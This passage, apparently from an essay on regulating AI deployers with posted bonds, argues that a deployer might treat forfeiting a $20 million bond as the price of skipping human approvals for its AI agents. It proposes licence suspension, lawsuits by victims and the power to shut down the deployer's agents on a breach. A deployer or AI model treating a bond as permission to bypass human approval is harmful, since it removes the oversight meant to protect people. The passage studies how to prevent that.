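People may also treat a posted bond as permission. The mining companies that defaulted because it was cheaper than restoring their sites in effect treated the bond as the price of leaving the damage behind. An AI deployer might likewise decide that $20 million is an acceptable price for skipping human approvals, especially if it expects to gain more than the regulator estimated. Officials might also inspect a deployer less often because it has posted a bond.

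The law can reduce this danger by making forfeiture only part of the penalty. Costanza and Cornwell regard bonds as a complement to regulation. An authority could take the $20 million, suspend the deployer's licence and leave the victims free to sue for the rest of their losses. If the deployer could cause a disaster nobody would survive, the authority should also be able to shut down the deployer's agents as soon as it discovers the breach, before deciding who gets the money.
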